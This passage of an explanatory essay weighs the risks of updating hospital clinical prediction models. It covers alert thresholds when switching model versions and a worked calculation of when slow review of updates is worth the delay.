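Slow procedures have a purpose, because an update can also harm patients. In the Toronto study, adjusting a model with more data from community hospitals consistently made it worse at academic hospitals. Longer training during an update also made the model lose what it had learned from earlier data. Subasri and colleagues list feedback loops as another risk, because an updated model can learn from outcomes that its own alerts have changed.

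Switching to a better model can produce too many alerts if the hospital keeps the old alert threshold. The count of COVID-19 alerts used a threshold of 6 for the first Epic model. At Michigan, a threshold of 14 on the second version already flags about 19% of patients, so a threshold of 6 would flag even more. The hospital has to check the new scores against local cases before it switches versions.

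The value of a review depends on how quickly the hospital would otherwise notice a bad update. Suppose a review takes 60 days and a good update prevents two missed cases a day. Delaying a good update for review then leads to 120 missed cases. Suppose also that a bad update adds ten missed cases a day and the review catches every bad update. If nobody would otherwise notice a bad update for six months, it would cause about 1,800 missed cases, and the review is worth the delay when more than about 6% of updates are bad. If monitoring would reveal it in ten days, it would cause 100 missed cases, and the review is worth the delay only when more than about 55% of updates are bad.

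This argument supports slow updates only where monitoring is poor, and it does not justify leaving a failing model in use during the review. A hospital can usually switch off alerts, as Michigan did in 2020, much faster than it can approve a new model. But staff then lose the correct alerts along with the false ones, so the hospital needs to measure, before an emergency, how many cases the model catches that doctors would otherwise miss.
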